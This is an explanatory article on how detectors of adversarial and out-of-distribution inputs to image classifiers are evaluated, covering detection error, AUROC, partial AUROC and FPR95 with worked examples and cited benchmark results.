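# Metrics for detectors of adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs: defense success rate, detection error and AUROC

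## What does a detector decide, and how are its mistakes counted?

A detector of adversarial or out-of-distribution inputs runs alongside a machine-learning model and decides, for each input, whether to let the model act or flag the input as suspect. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make the model err. An out-of-distribution input comes from outside the kind of data on which the model learned. A detector can flag an input that was fine or let through one that was not, and the metrics used to grade detectors all build on these two kinds of mistake. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks suspect inputs above ordinary ones, and the false positive rate at 95 percent true positive rate gives the error at one fixed setting. Detection error averages the rates of the two mistakes. Defense success rate, common in work on ensembles of models, is the share of attacks that a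 defense repairs or flags.

What happens after a detector flags an input depends on the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. It rejects images that fail its quality standards or contain anomalies, and human experts take over those cases. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, are less satisfied with defenses that can only flag inputs, because applications such as self-driving cars and disease diagnosis may not tolerate the interruption. IDx-DR suggests that diagnosis sometimes can.

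### A classifier and two ways to fool it

Most of this research uses image classifiers, neural networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small color photographs, has ten labels, including airplane, cat and truck. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (Wei and Liu, 2020) studies a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 94.8 percent of unaltered test images correctly.

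For each label *i* such a network computes a raw number *z<sub>i</sub>*, a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the label with the largest *p<sub>i</sub>*, and that largest value is its softmax confidence. Suppose there were only three labels, with logits 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence is 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94. If the top logit rises to 6, the confidence rises to about 0.99.

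A classifier that gives a label a probability of 0.99 may be right less than 99 percent of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91 percent. They attribute much of this to the exponential function in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The probabilities also have to add up to 1 over the known labels, and there is no label for "none of these".

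Wei and Liu's CIFAR-10 classifier labels a picture of a cell phone "airplane". The cell phone is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input because it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in this case none of the model's labels is correct. An unaltered input from the same distribution as the training data is called in-distribution, or normal. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define OOD inputs by their distribution, whereas Lu and colleagues define them by whether they fall outside the training categories. The cell phone is OOD under both definitions, but a horse in thick fog might be OOD only under the first, since the picture looks different from the training data but "horse" is still the right label.

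The same classifier correctly labels one photograph of a horse with confidence 0.983. Wei and Liu ran eleven attacks on that photograph. An attack searches for a small change to the pixels that changes the label, often by following the network's gradients, which show how the output responds to each pixel. In symbols, it searches for an altered image *x′* as close as possible to the original *x* such that *f(x′) ≠ f(x)*, where *f* is the classifier. After every attack, the classifier labeled the horse a bird or an airplane, in some cases with confidence 1. The altered images are adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gets them wrong.

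"Deceptive input" covers both the altered horse and the cell phone, though the term fits the cell phone slightly less well because it could turn up by accident. The altered horse still has a correct label that a defense might recover, but a defense can at best flag the cell phone.

### Scores and votes

A threshold detector computes one number for each input, the detection score, and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest score comes from the softmax. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the maximum softmax probability tends to be lower for OOD and misclassified inputs than for correctly classified ones, although its absolute values are misleading. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) subtracts this maximum from 1, so that a higher score marks a more suspicious input. The unaltered horse then scores 0.017. With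 the threshold at 0.1, the detector passes the horse and flags any input on which the classifier's confidence is below 0.9.

Some detectors give suspicious inputs lower scores. ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image to widen the gap between the scores of normal and OOD inputs, then flags the image if the resulting softmax score is low. Flipping the sign of the score converts one scale into the other. From here on, a higher score always means a more suspicious input.

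The altered horse shows a weakness of the softmax score. When an attack drives the confidence to 1, the suspicion score drops to 0, and the altered picture seems less suspicious than the original. How often this happens depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Wei and Liu measured a mean confidence in the wrong label of 0.99 for one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses optimization to find a small change that fools the classifier. The mean was 0.39 for one version of JSMA, an attack that concentrates on the most influential pixels. A softmax threshold therefore has a fair chance of catching the JSMA images but very little chance of catching the Carlini-Wagner ones. Other scores use more than the confidence. One example is the nearest-neighbor method that *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) applies to a CIFAR-10 classifier, though its results also vary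 by attack.

An ensemble defense puts the input to several models and acts on how far they agree. Wei and Liu's system, XEnsemble, checks the original classifier against a team drawn from five others with the same ten labels. The idea is that models with different inner workings may all get a deceptive input wrong, but will seldom get it wrong in the same way. On the cell phone, the five models answered as follows:

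| Model | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | automobile |
| 2 | dog |
| 3 | truck |
| 4 | dog |
| 5 | automobile |

A team of models 1, 3 and 4 gives three different answers, so the defense flags the picture. A team of models 2, 4 and 5 has two votes for "dog", and the defense passes the cell phone as a dog. (When the team agrees on a label that differs from the original classifier's, the defense outputs the team's label; with an adversarial example that can repair the error.)

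Detecting bad inputs by checking whether models disagree depends on the models making different mistakes, and an attacker may be able to prevent that. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) proposes a defense based on disagreement but acknowledges that an attack may lead the models to the same confident wrong answer. A check on disagreement alone might not reject such an input.

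Wei and Liu say a strength of their design is that it has no tuned threshold, so they do not have to set a cut-off using samples of the OOD data they hope to catch. That is an advantage, but I would not call the design threshold-free, because of the vote.

Wei and Liu flag an input unless at least half of the models agree, which amounts to a cut-off of 0.5 on a measure of agreement. *AMDS* (2026), a defense for network intrusion detection, has six classifiers vote on each input and uses the variance of their predictions as a numeric warning signal, which is effectively a detection score.

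### Four outcomes

Whatever goes on inside the detector, each input is either normal or deceptive, and the detector either flags it or does not.

| | Detector flags the input | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal input** | false alarm | correct pass |
| **Deceptive input** | detection | miss |

Three rates follow from the table:

- The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags: false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes).
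- The miss rate is the share of deceptive inputs that it does not flag: misses / (misses + detections).
- The detection rate is one minus the miss rate.

Each rate is calculated from one row of the table, so it does not depend on how many normal and deceptive inputs the test contains. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does depend on that mix. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that when one class is far more common, a detector can reach high accuracy by always guessing that class. If 10 inputs in 1,000 are deceptive, a detector that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate but has a miss rate of 100 percent.

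The table also leaves out the classifier's ordinary errors. At 94.8 percent accuracy, Wei and Liu's classifier mislabels about 52 of every 1,000 normal images. If the detector lets those images through, they count as correct passes, because the detector is scored on whether it recognizes deceptive inputs, not on whether the label is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat predicting such errors as a separate task. The separation is less clear for an ensemble that replaces labels, since it changes the answer as well as deciding whether to give one.

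### Which class is "positive"?

Most papers instead use the terms "true positive" and "false positive", but the field does not agree on which class is positive, so "false positive rate" can refer to either kind of mistake. If the deceptive class is positive, a false positive is a normal input that the detector flags (a false alarm). If the normal class is positive, a false positive is a deceptive input that the detector accepts (a miss).

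Papers and software differ on whether normal or OOD inputs count as positive. Liang and colleagues treated normal images as positive in 2017, as did *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for OOD detection, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *MorphSNN* (2026) and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) instead define a false positive as a normal input that the detector flags. The evaluation library `detectors` labels normal inputs 1 and OOD inputs 0, while pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* treats OOD inputs as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes studies for referring to one another while switching between the two calculations without saying so.

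Sometimes the switch happens within a single paper. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD inputs as positive, but measures its false positive rate at the point where 95 percent of the *normal* data is correctly classified. Wei and Liu count flagged normal inputs as false positives when they define detection error, but a few pages later they count accepted OOD inputs instead. Lu and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of OOD inputs that pass as normal, which is a miss rate, but then say it shows a tendency toward false alarms. Wei and colleagues define it differently again, as the share of adversarial examples that the defense could have repaired but flagged instead.

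Naming the mistake avoids these problems. *In or Out?* (2023) comes close when it describes a detector as accepting or rejecting inputs and explains its false positive rate as the fraction of OOD inputs falsely accepted. "Miss rate" means the same thing and doesn't depend on which class is called positive.

### A detector with known scores

The rates are easy to calculate for a hypothetical detector whose scores follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for each type of input. The scores of normal inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of deceptive inputs have mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Deceptive inputs score higher on average, but their scores are more spread out, and some fall in the range typical of normal inputs.

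Write Φ(*z*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. At a threshold *t*, the two rates are

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = 1-\Phi(t), \qquad \text{miss rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-3}{2}\right)$$

Dividing by 2 converts the distance from the deceptive mean into standard deviations. If *t* is 1.645, then 1 − Φ(1.645) is 0.05, so the detector flags 50 of 1,000 normal inputs. For deceptive inputs, (1.645 − 3)/2 is −0.6775, and Φ(−0.6775) is about 0.249, so the detector misses about 249 of 1,000 and catches the other 751.

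Liang and colleagues also compare detectors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, setting the threshold so that 95 percent of normal images pass. They report a miss rate of 34.7 percent for the plain softmax score and 4.3 percent for ODIN, using a DenseNet classifier with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and cropped TinyImageNet images as the OOD data. The invented detector's miss rate of 24.9 percent falls between these two.

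Nothing forces anyone to choose 1.645. Each threshold gives its own pair of false-alarm rate and miss rate, called an operating point:

| Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 normal inputs | Misses per 1,000 deceptive inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 67 |
| 1 | 159 | 159 |
| 1.645 | 50 | 249 |
| 3 | 1 | 500 |

The detector and its scores are the same in every row. Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.645 results in 109 fewer false alarms per 1,000 normal inputs, but the detector misses 90 more deceptive ones.

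## What does AUROC measure, and what does it hide?

Each threshold on a detector's score gives one operating point, a pair of false-alarm and detection rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory, plots these points for all thresholds, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. AUROC is the area under this curve. It is 0.5 for a detector whose scores carry no information and 1 for a detector that scores every deceptive input above every normal one.

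### Drawing the curve

Suppose a detector scores five normal inputs at 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and five deceptive inputs at 0.08, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. With the threshold above 0.90, the detector flags nothing, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 0 and the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged deceptive input raises the detection rate by 0.2 and moves the curve up, and each newly flagged normal input raises the false-alarm rate by 0.2 and moves the curve right.

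| Newly flagged score | Input | Step | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | deceptive | up | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.70 | deceptive | up | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.60 | normal | right | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | deceptive | up | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | deceptive | up | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | normal | right | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | normal | right | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.08 | deceptive | up | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.05 | normal | right | 0.8 | 1 |
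| 0.02 | normal | right | 1 | 1 |

With thousands of inputs the steps become too small to see. For the hypothetical detector with bell-curve scores (mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for normal inputs, mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for deceptive ones), the curve has an exact formula. A false-alarm rate of *f* requires a threshold of −Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*f*), where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of Φ. Putting that threshold into the detection rate gives

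$$\text{ROC}(f) = \Phi\!\left(1.5 + 0.5\,\Phi^{-1}(f)\right)$$

At *f* = 0.05 this is Φ(0.6775), or 0.751, the detection rate found earlier for a threshold of 1.645.

### From area to pairs

The area under the staircase consists of five columns, one for each normal input, each a fifth wide. A column's height is the share of deceptive inputs that score higher than its normal input, because the detector flags those first as the threshold falls. The first column's normal input scores 0.60, and two of the five deceptive inputs score higher, so the column's height is 0.4. The others have heights 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, so the area is (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.80.

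Counting pairs gives the same answer. Five normal and five deceptive inputs make 25 pairs, and the deceptive input has the higher score in 2 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20 of them, or 80 percent. So AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Nothing in the argument depends on these particular scores. In general, for deceptive scores *d<sub>i</sub>* and normal scores *n<sub>j</sub>*,

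$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_D\, n_N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} S(d_i, n_j)$$

where *n<sub>D</sub>* and *n<sub>N</sub>* are the numbers of deceptive and normal inputs, and *S* is 1 if the deceptive input scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 otherwise.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this rule to radiologists. In its example, one reader rated 109 CT images on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal images make 2,958 pairs. The reader ranked 2,487 of them correctly and gave both images the same rating in 310, so the AUROC is (2,487 + 155)/2,958, or 0.893. The formula in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) leaves out the half point for ties and would give 0.841 on these ratings. Leaving it out hardly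 matters for finely graded scores, but it does matter for coarse ones, such as the number of models in an ensemble that disagree.

We can calculate the bell-curve detector's AUROC without counting. The difference between a random deceptive score and a random normal score also follows a bell curve, with mean 3 − 0 = 3 and variance 4 + 1 = 5. The deceptive input scores higher when this difference is above zero, which has probability Φ(3/√5) = Φ(1.342), or about 0.91.

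The columns also show that AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* presents both this interpretation and the one about pairs.

### What leaves AUROC unchanged

AUROC needs no threshold because the curve covers all of them. It also does not depend on the base rate, the share of inputs that are deceptive. If we replace each of the five normal inputs with 100 copies of itself, there are 2,500 pairs, the deceptive input scores higher in 2,000 of them, and AUROC is still 0.80. But at a threshold of 0.35, the detector now raises 100 false alarms for every four detections, up from one.

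The pair count depends only on which score in each pair is higher, so AUROC stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores. Replacing the ten scores with their ranks from 1 to 10, for example, would not affect it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all of ADNEX's estimates by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but no patient would then reach the 10 percent probability at which experts often recommend advanced surgery.

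ODIN's rescaling of the logits, by contrast, can improve AUROC only because it can reorder images. ODIN divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. If one image has logits 10, 9 and 0 and another has 2, 0 and 0, their softmax confidences are 0.73 and 0.79, so the first looks more suspicious. Dividing all the logits by 10 changes the confidences to 0.44 and 0.38, so the second looks more suspicious.

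Finally, AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, so it avoids the confusion that surrounds "false positive rate". If normal inputs are positive, a higher score has to mean "more normal", so all the scores change sign. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, correctly ordered pairs stay correctly ordered, because *d* > *n* is the same statement as −*n* > −*d*. Swapping the labels without changing the signs gives 0.20 instead of 0.80.

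These properties explain much of AUROC's appeal. Hendrycks and Gimpel wanted to compare detectors on tasks with very different proportions of normal and abnormal inputs, where accuracy can mislead. The right threshold depends on how one weighs misses against false alarms, and AUROC let them avoid choosing one. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the base rate, because they considered AUROC less than ideal when the base rates of the two classes differ greatly.

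The field followed Hendrycks and Gimpel in reporting AUROC. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found no work on OOD detection that omitted it, and Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, still call it the standard metric. Hendrycks and Gimpel also offered a grading scale in a footnote, from "fail" below 60 percent to "excellent" above 90, but called the scale debatable and imprecise. Van Calster and colleagues reject such cut-offs because AUROC ignores the consequences of a model's mistakes, so no AUROC value is enough to make a model useful.

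### Equal areas, different detectors

AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, giving each the same weight. If a system can tolerate false alarms on at most 5 percent of normal inputs, only the leftmost twentieth of the ROC plot is relevant, and that strip can contribute at most 0.05 to the area. The rest of the AUROC comes from thresholds that cause too many false alarms for the system to use.

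The 2017 results of Liang and colleagues show how much AUROC can hide. Along with AUROC, they report the false positive rate at 95 percent true positive rate (FPR95), which in their paper is the share of out-of-distribution images the detector misses when it flags 5 percent of normal images. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 labels, and DenseNet and Wide ResNet are two network designs.

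| Classifier and normal data | OOD images | Detector | AUROC (%) | Miss rate at 5% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | cropped TinyImageNet | softmax | 83.0 | 67.8 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | uniform noise | softmax | 83.2 | 88.3 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | softmax | 84.3 | 99.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | resized TinyImageNet | softmax | 91.0 | 45.6 |
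| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | resized TinyImageNet | ODIN | 92.1 | 25.5 |

The DenseNet detector has about the same AUROC on uniform noise as on cropped photographs. But at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it catches 32.2 percent of the photographs and only 11.7 percent of the noise images. The Wide ResNet detector has a higher AUROC on Gaussian noise than either of those, yet at the same false-alarm rate it catches only 0.8 percent of the noise images, while flagging images at random would catch 5 percent.

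To see how this can happen, suppose every noise image got the same score, with 84 percent of normal images below it and 16 percent above. Each noise image would outscore 84 percent of normal images, so AUROC would be 0.84. But a threshold low enough to catch the noise would also flag the 16 percent of normal images that score higher. At any false-alarm rate below 16 percent, the detector would catch no noise images. Something similar probably happened with the Wide ResNet. Noise images resemble one another, and this classifier mislabels about a fifth of its normal test images, so it may well assign low confidence to many of those normal images.

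In the last two rows of the table, AUROC makes a large improvement look small. ODIN raises it by only 1.1 points but cuts the miss rate at 5 percent false alarms from 45.6 to 25.5 percent. This may be partly because Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings to minimize exactly this miss rate on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset. ODIN also seems to do worse than softmax elsewhere on the ROC curve, so the two curves probably cross. With normal images as the positive class, the area under the precision-recall curve fell slightly, from 89.7 to 89.0, which should not happen if ODIN's ROC curve lay above the softmax curve everywhere.

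Newer detectors with similar AUROCs can also have very different false alarm rates. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests whether detectors catch faults while a trained agent plays a simulated moon-landing game. The best detector has an AUROC of 0.919 for a stuck actuator and 0.927 for a fault that rescales the game's physics. To catch 95 percent of the anomalous time steps, the best detector has to flag 50.9 percent of normal ones for the first fault and 17.0 percent for the second. On another fault, the best detector depends on the metric, though neither choice would be much use in practice. The one with the higher AUROC, 0.636, has to flag 87.6 percent of normal steps, while the other has to flag 76.4 percent despite an AUROC of 0.489, which is slightly worse than chance.

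False-alarm rates can also seem less serious than they are. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), an audit of anomaly detection in surveillance video, converted them into alarms per hour. Even when the training and test videos came from the same dataset, a threshold that caught 90 percent of anomalous frames raised a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour, or nearly three quarters of all frames at ten frames per second. A real system would presumably merge neighboring flagged frames into one alarm, but a person could hardly review the alarms that remained.

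Another problem is that AUROC rises with any difference between the two sets of scores, including differences unrelated to what the detector is meant to detect. The faults in *OOD-RL-Bench* start partway through an episode, and some detectors' scores drift upward as an episode goes on. When *OOD-RL-Bench* labeled the later steps of fault-free episodes as anomalous, one detector still had an AUROC of 0.812. On episodes with real faults, that detector's AUROC was 0.901 when the normal steps came from earlier in the episode, but only 0.539 when each anomalous step was compared with a normal step from the same point in an episode.

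Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that AUROC also ignores the size of the gap between normal and OOD scores, because it depends only on the order of the scores. They simulated detectors with perfect AUROC, including one with a wide gap and one where the two groups almost touched. They would rather deploy the detector with the wide gap, because a slightly misplaced threshold causes fewer errors. Their alternative, AUTC, is the average of the areas under two curves, which show the false-alarm rate and the miss rate as the threshold runs from 0 to 1. Lower is better. With TinyImageNet as the OOD data, ODIN has a better AUROC than another method, SNGP (99.1 versus 97.4 percent), but a worse AUTC (33.6 versus 26.4).

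The worry about misplaced thresholds is reasonable, but AUTC doesn't address it very well. It is sensitive to transformations of the scores, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could push every score below a chosen threshold toward 0 and every score above it toward 1, and improve a detector's AUTC without changing any decision at that threshold.

### Partial AUROC

Another response is to keep the ROC curve but measure only the part that matters. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, worked out how to do this for cases where some false-alarm rates are of no interest. For a range from *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>2</sub>, the partial AUROC is

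$$\text{pAUROC}(f_1, f_2) = \int_{f_1}^{f_2} \text{ROC}(f)\, df$$

In terms of pairs, this keeps only the normal inputs with the highest scores, which are the ones that cause false alarms at a strict threshold. With the ten scores above and false-alarm rates up to 0.2, only the normal input that scored 0.60 is left. The deceptive input scores higher in two of its five pairs, so the average detection rate is 0.4 instead of 0.8.

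Dodd and Pepe (2003), in *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression*, say the range should depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Screening a healthy population calls for low false-alarm rates, since false alarms are a serious burden when nearly everybody is healthy. In diagnosis, it may be more important not to miss a disease, so the range can cover high detection rates instead. Research on detecting abnormal machine sounds has settled on a convention, which *Sub-Band Spectral Matching with Localized Score Aggregation for Robust Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) follows by reporting full AUROC together with partial AUROC for false-alarm rates up to 0.1.

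The price is that the numbers become harder to compare. A perfect detector gets a raw partial area of only 0.1 over that range, and a useless one gets 0.005. Dividing by the width of the range turns the area into an average detection rate. McClish's standardization, which the statistical package *pROC* offers, instead rescales the area so that a useless detector always gets 0.5 and a perfect one 1:

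$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\text{pAUROC}-\text{min}}{\text{max}-\text{min}}\right)$$

Here min and max are the areas for a useless and a perfect detector over the same range. The bell-curve detector gets the following values:

| False-alarm rates included | Raw area | Average detection rate | Standardized area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.910 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0 to 0.10 | 0.073 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
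| 0 to 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

All nine numbers describe one detector. A paper that reports "partial AUROC 0.86" has to give the range and the scaling so that readers can compare it with another paper's 0.73. The same problem arises with ADNEX, which has an AUROC of 0.91 but a partial AUROC of 0.14 out of a possible 0.20 when only detection rates above 0.8 count.

Unlike full AUROC, partial AUROC also depends on which class counts as positive. If a paper counts normal inputs as positive and restricts the "false positive rate" to at most 0.1, it limits misses rather than false alarms and so measures a different part of the curve.

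Comparisons over a narrow range of false-alarm rates are also less certain, because they use fewer normal inputs. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that tests based on partial areas can lack statistical power and depend strongly on the chosen range. McClish compared readings of CT scans made with and without the patient's history. The difference was statistically significant at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, but not over the range from 0 to 10 percent.

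Van Calster and colleagues go further and argue that partial AUROC has no basis in decision theory. Whether a requirement such as "at least 90 percent sensitivity" is worth meeting depends on the base rate and on how many false alarms it brings. Their argument is less convincing when the limit comes from a practical constraint. If a team can review only 200 flagged images a day, for example, that capacity limits the false-alarm rate it can accept, whatever the detector's other qualities.

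### The case for measuring the ranking

Van Calster and colleagues defend the full AUROC and see "no grounds" to call it misleading when deceptive cases are rare. They argue that AUROC measures ranking and was never meant to account for base rates or how serious each kind of error is, so critics are wrong to fault it for leaving these out. That seems right, but it doesn't make AUROC sufficient on its own. Their list of essentials for a medical model also includes a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome.

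Ranking also matters for a mathematical reason. Paplhám and colleagues point to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which implies that the best possible score for an input *x* is the likelihood ratio, the probability of *x* under the OOD distribution divided by its probability under the normal one. No other score has a higher detection rate at any false-alarm rate, so none has a higher AUROC. A detector that used this score would therefore not have to sacrifice performance at 5 percent false alarms to get a good AUROC.

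Even the bell-curve detector falls slightly short of this ideal. Because deceptive scores are more spread out, a score of −4 is more likely to come from a deceptive input than from a normal one, yet the detector ranks it among the least suspicious. The likelihood ratio here is lowest at −1 and rises in both directions, so ranking inputs by how far their scores are from −1 raises AUROC from 0.910 to 0.913. Changing the threshold on the original score can't produce this improvement, because it doesn't change the order of the inputs.

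Real detectors only approximate the likelihood ratio, and they do so better on some inputs than on others, so their ROC curves can cross. If one curve lies above another throughout, its detector has the higher AUROC and is better at every false-alarm rate, so we can choose it without knowing the eventual threshold. If the curves cross, the better detector depends on the false-alarm rate the system can tolerate.

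## What does the false positive rate at 95 percent true positive rate measure?

The false positive rate at 95 percent true positive rate, or FPR95, is the share of negative inputs that a detector wrongly labels positive at the threshold where it misses 5 percent of positive inputs. When the ROC curves of two detectors cross, a comparison has to use a specific point on each curve, and FPR95 is the usual choice. The mistakes it measures depend on which class a paper counts as positive, so two papers can both calculate FPR95 correctly and report different quantities.

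### The calculation

1. Sort the detection scores of the positive class.
2. Set the threshold so that 95 percent of that class is on the correct side (below it for normal inputs, above it for deceptive ones).
3. Count the share of the other class that is on the wrong side.

In a test with 10,000 normal and 10,000 deceptive inputs, the threshold depends on which class is treated as positive. If normal inputs are positive, the threshold is the 9,500th-lowest normal score. The detector flags the 500 normal inputs above it, and FPR95 is the share of deceptive inputs that it fails to flag. If deceptive inputs are positive, the threshold is the 500th-lowest deceptive score, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags.

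Like AUROC, FPR95 depends only on the order of the scores and not on the base rate. A useless detector that scores inputs at random has an FPR95 of 95 percent, because a threshold that passes 95 percent of normal inputs also passes 95 percent of deceptive ones.

Tied scores can raise FPR95 further. If every input had the same score, the detector could only flag everything or nothing, and FPR95 would be 100 percent. Ties may explain ODIN's results on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. *What Information Matters?* (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026) lists an AUROC of 49.9 percent, about what random scores would give, but an FPR95 of 100 percent.

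### One detector, two values

The two readings can be far apart, as they are for the detector with bell-curve scores (mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for normal inputs, mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for deceptive ones).

With normal inputs positive, FPR95 is the miss rate already found at a threshold of 1.645, which is 24.9 percent.

With deceptive inputs positive, 5 percent of deceptive scores have to lie below the threshold. That puts it 1.645 standard deviations below the deceptive mean:

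$$t = 3 - 1.645 \times 2 = -0.29, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = 1-\Phi(-0.29) = 0.614$$

FPR95 is now a false-alarm rate of 61.4 percent. The detector hasn't changed, but someone who read that figure as a miss rate would think the detector much worse at catching deceptive inputs than it is.

Both values come from the same ROC curve. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 on the horizontal axis, the curve has a height of 0.751. In the miss-rate reading, FPR95 is the remaining distance to the top of the plot, 0.249. In the false-alarm reading, FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at which the curve reaches a detection rate of 0.95, which is 0.614. Neither point constrains the rest of the curve much. A detector that misses 24.9 percent of deceptive inputs at 5 percent false alarms could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.71 to 0.99.

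The gap between 24.9 and 61.4 comes from the wider spread of the deceptive scores. If deceptive scores have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and normal scores still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the two readings are

$$\text{miss rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645-\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(1.645\,\sigma-\mu)$$

When *σ* is 1, the two formulas give the same FPR95. A second detector with *σ* = 1 and *μ* = 1.90 has the same AUROC as ours, 0.91, and an FPR95 of 40 percent on either reading. Our detector's FPR95 is better than that on the miss-rate reading, at 24.9 percent, but worse on the false-alarm reading, at 61.4 percent, so which detector ranks higher can depend on the choice of positive class.

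Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in one of the nine detectors they simulated, and they warn that reporting only one side can mislead. Another detector had an AUROC above 95 percent and did well on every standard metric except the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### ODIN's headline result

Liang and colleagues give ODIN's main result in the abstract of their 2017 paper as an FPR95 of 4.3 percent, down from 34.7 percent for the plain softmax score. Both figures come from a DenseNet test with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and cropped TinyImageNet images as the out-of-distribution data. Normal images count as positive, so the FPR95 is the share of TinyImageNet images that the detector missed.

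The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. TinyImageNet also has 10,000, of which Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 for tuning. In images, the result is approximately this:

| Images | Detector | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 CIFAR-10 | softmax or ODIN | 9,500 | 500 |
| 9,000 TinyImageNet | softmax | 3,120 | 5,880 |
| 9,000 TinyImageNet | ODIN | 390 | 8,610 |

ODIN lets through about an eighth as many OOD images as softmax does. Both detectors also reject 500 normal CIFAR-10 images, though not necessarily the same 500. These rejections are easy to forget because the metric fixes their rate in advance. Even with an FPR95 of zero, which ODIN reached on images of pure noise, a detector still rejects 5 percent of normal images.

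The tuning helped ODIN somewhat. Liang and colleagues tried 210 combinations of ten temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes, and kept the one with the lowest FPR95 on the 1,000 tuning images. For the headline result, this was a temperature of 1,000 and a perturbation of 0.0012. One of the combinations was a temperature of 1 with no perturbation, which is the plain softmax score, so ODIN could not do worse than softmax on the tuning images. It could have done worse on the other 9,000, but the gap of 30 percentage points there is too large to explain by lucky settings. Liang and colleagues also report that the choice of OOD images for tuning seems to matter little.

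The 4.3 percent depends on the normal data. With the same network design trained on CIFAR-100 instead, ODIN missed 17.3 percent of the cropped TinyImageNet images and 49.5 percent of the images in iSUN, a collection of scenes.

### The same number under other names

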